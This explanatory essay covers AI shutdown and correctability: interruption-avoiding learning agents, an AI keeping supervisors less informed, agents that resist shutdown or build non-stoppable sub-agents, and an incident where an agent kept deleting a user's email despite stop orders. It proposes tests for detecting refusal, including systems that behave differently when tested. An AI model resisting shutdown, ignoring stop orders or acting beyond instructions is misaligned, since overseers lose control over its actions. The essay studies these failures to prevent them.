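Garber and colleagues prove two general results about who should decide. If the human has all the information the AI has, the AI can always wait for her without lowering the payoff. If the AI has all the information the human has, it never needs to wait. Either party can therefore be given the decision if it has all the other's information, but merely having more information than the other is not enough.

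Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make an AI wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant does best by always waiting. Showing her the full number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then does best by waiting for only one of the two types of code.

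Limited communication can also make it better for an AI to act without waiting for a human's decision. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one extra possible message changes its best strategy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. But an AI that can report everything it observes can always wait for the human's decision.

In the file example, a complete report is a single bit, "legacy" or "modern". With that report, the human could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. She could also get 2 by telling the assistant which version she has and letting it decide. When delay is harmful, telling the assistant in advance is the better use of the link, which supports setting goals and limits beforehand.

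These results assume a single decision, a rational human and free feedback. Real supervisors may not consider what the assistant's request reveals. In that case, giving them more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant could gain by keeping them less informed.

The games also assume that the human and the machine share the same payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise that function could still do harm. This limitation is serious because people most need a stop order when the machine's goals are wrong.

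### Machines that learn and machines that start others

A machine that learns from experience can learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody intended it to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Half its outdoor attempts earn nothing, so their average reward is only 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

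"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learning system as safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. Q-learning, a common method, already meets this definition. It values each action by the best action available afterwards, even if a person forces the system to take a different one. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the system actually took, so interruptions distort what it learns. Replacing the forced action in that calculation with one the system would have chosen itself solves the problem.

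The proofs require the robot to keep exploring, so it must sometimes carry on after somebody presses the button, though less often as it learns. Under one schedule the proofs allow, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. Designers could make this share smaller, but a robot that can hurt people should do this part of its learning in simulation.

Stopping one machine isn't enough if it has already set others to work. Soares and colleagues therefore require a corrigible agent to create only agents that also obey shutdown orders. They show how a natural design fails this test. The design adjusts the agent's goals so that the agent expects the same value whether or not people press the shutdown button. This removes the simplest reasons to resist, but it also means the agent gains nothing by making shutdown work. If it writes the software for heavy machinery on a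 building site, it won't accept even a tiny delay to make the machinery halt on command.

Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers have made little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

Engineers have an easier task when they build every layer themselves. In a hierarchy like Scout AI's, they could give each drone its own stop command, so people could halt a strike without going through the planning model. They would still have to decide what "stop" means. Soares and colleagues point out that stopping heavy machinery immediately may endanger people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished building could keep some of the machinery running for days.

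### Rules for a lost link

A component that has lost contact can't check whether its orders still stand, so designers have to choose its behaviour in advance. Many drones return to their launch point when they lose the signal. This is sensible over a farm, but in war it lets an enemy with a jammer send the drones home, and perhaps follow them to the people who launched them. The rule also fails if the drone can't determine its position.

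Another option is to give edge components authority that expires, as on Carey's map. If people must renew that authority regularly, they can withdraw it by not renewing it, even if no stop order can get through.

A shorter permission stops a drone sooner after it loses contact, but it also causes more mistaken stops. Suppose the strategic layer sends a renewal every 10 seconds, and interference destroys one in ten at random. If permission lasts 60 seconds, the drone stops by mistake only after missing six renewals in a row, which happens about once in four months of continuous flying. If it lasts 20 seconds, the drone stops after missing two in a row, which happens about every 18 minutes.

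The longer permission allows up to a minute of unwanted action, which is too long if time to harm is 30 seconds. In practice, renewals are also lost in bursts, such as when a drone flies behind a hill, so six missed renewals in a row would be much more common than calculated.

Expiry can also distort a machine's behaviour if the machine knows when its permission will end. A drone that is permitted to strike until 14:30 might learn to take a poor shot at 14:29. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, because the machine should prepare for them but not resist them. Until someone solves this problem, the software that enforces the expiry should be separate from the software that chooses the targets.

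### Always and never

The opposite choice is to delegate in advance, so that edge components gain authority when they lose the link. Nuclear command is the best-known example. The political scientist Peter Feaver called its central difficulty the "always/never" problem. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a valid order, and never to work otherwise.

These demands conflict when an enemy attacks the leaders or their communications. If every launch needs a fresh order, a successful attack on the capital could prevent any response, which fails the "always" test. Letting commanders launch without a fresh order fails the "never" test, because a mistaken or disobedient commander could start a nuclear war. Feaver calls systems that favour "always" delegative and those that favour "never" assertive.

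American presidents have both delegated authority to use nuclear weapons and imposed physical controls on their use. In the late 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president. In 1962, John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe that would open only with a code. The locks protected against unauthorised use, but during a war the code had to reach the weapon. British prime ministers delegate through sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

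A lost link to a commander is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose harmless faults cut the link once a year, while an attack that would cut it has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A lost link then means an attack only about one time in 1,000, so a rule that treated it as permission to fire would nearly always give that permission when there was no attack. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly also checked for signs of nuclear explosions, and it left the launch to a duty crew.

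Delegation makes sense for a nuclear deterrent because without it, an enemy would have a reason to cut communications to prevent retaliation. Few edge components serve as deterrents in this way, and authority that expires suits an attack drone better. Delegated nuclear authority also went mostly to trained officers, who could doubt the evidence in front of them.

### An agent that kept deleting email

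In February 2026, a software agent called OpenClaw began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. The agent ran on a small computer elsewhere in Yue's home, and Yue was giving it orders by phone. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

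Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, Yue sent it three orders: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands to delete email. Yue ran to the computer and killed the agent's processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

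Compaction explains why the agent started deleting email but not why it kept going. OpenClaw's code suggests a reason. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change its developers made at about that time, shows that, besides the command "/stop", the software had previously recognised only six words as orders to end a run: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Each of these words worked only as a complete message.

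None of Yue's messages matched the old list of stop phrases. The new code added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and OpenClaw (2026) added "do not do that" in the same month's release. It isn't certain which version Yue was using, but if it had the old list, "stop" alone would probably have ended the run.

According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, other messages now guide the agent at its next step by default, but some settings hold them until the run ends. A stop order held this way could reach the right computer within a second and still take effect after the last email was gone.

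When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it had violated the instruction, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. A language model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, and the lost instruction and the short list of stop words are enough to explain what happened without assuming disobedience.

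People often describe all such cases as a machine refusing to stop, but the failures are different and need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The order never arrives | A drone whose link is jammed | Permission that expires |
| The software doesn't recognise the order | Probably Yue's stop messages | A stop button that bypasses the AI model |
| The component loses an earlier instruction | Yue's instruction to wait | Limits stored and enforced outside the conversation |
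| The component recognises the order and carries on | The machine that Soares and colleagues worry about | Better goals or training, and a power switch it can't control |

The email case is good evidence that people can lose control of an agent that has no motive to resist them, but not that the agent put its own judgement above Yue's. Yue could also walk over to the computer, which isn't possible with a drone in flight.

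OpenClaw's "/stop" command also ends any sub-agents that the run has started. This is close to what Soares and colleagues ask for, except that ordinary software enforces it regardless of the agent's goals. But OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent itself to end commands running in the background, which is little help if the agent is what has gone wrong.

### Tests that would settle the matter

To test whether edge components stay correctable, testers could send stop orders at random moments during realistic work while delaying, damaging or cutting the link. For each order, they should record whether it arrived, whether the software recognised it, and whether the component and everything it had started stopped. They should also measure how long this took and compare it with how long the component would take to cause harm. If an agent is deleting emails, for example, an order that stops it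 after the last email is gone should count as a failure.

Test tasks have to be as long and complicated as those in real use. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, in which the agent shortens the conversation to free memory, so weeks of success there did not reveal the problem. Testers should fill the agent's memory until compaction occurs, then check whether each limit still holds. They should also let people word their own stop orders under pressure, because a list of approved phrases will work perfectly in a test that uses only those phrases.

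To detect refusal, testers could give a component clear evidence that its supervisor is mistaken, then order it to stop. If it stops as reliably as when the supervisor is right, better information hasn't made it less correctable. If it stops less often, and the logs show that it received and recognised the order, it is putting its own judgement ahead of the supervisor's. Some systems may behave differently when they detect a test, so these orders should look like ordinary ones.

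Stops are easy to test many times in simulation. About 3,000 successful stops in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fails under similar conditions. Testers could use the same simulated missions to compare rules for lost links. They would run each outage with a return-home rule, with permissions that last for different lengths of time, and with delegated authority, then add up the harm from stopping by mistake and from acting on old orders.

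If most failures came from lost or unrecognised orders, engineers could fix them with expiring permissions and stop controls outside the AI model. If components often recognised an order but carried on anyway, clearer messages and faster links wouldn't help, and people would need a power cutoff that the component couldn't block.
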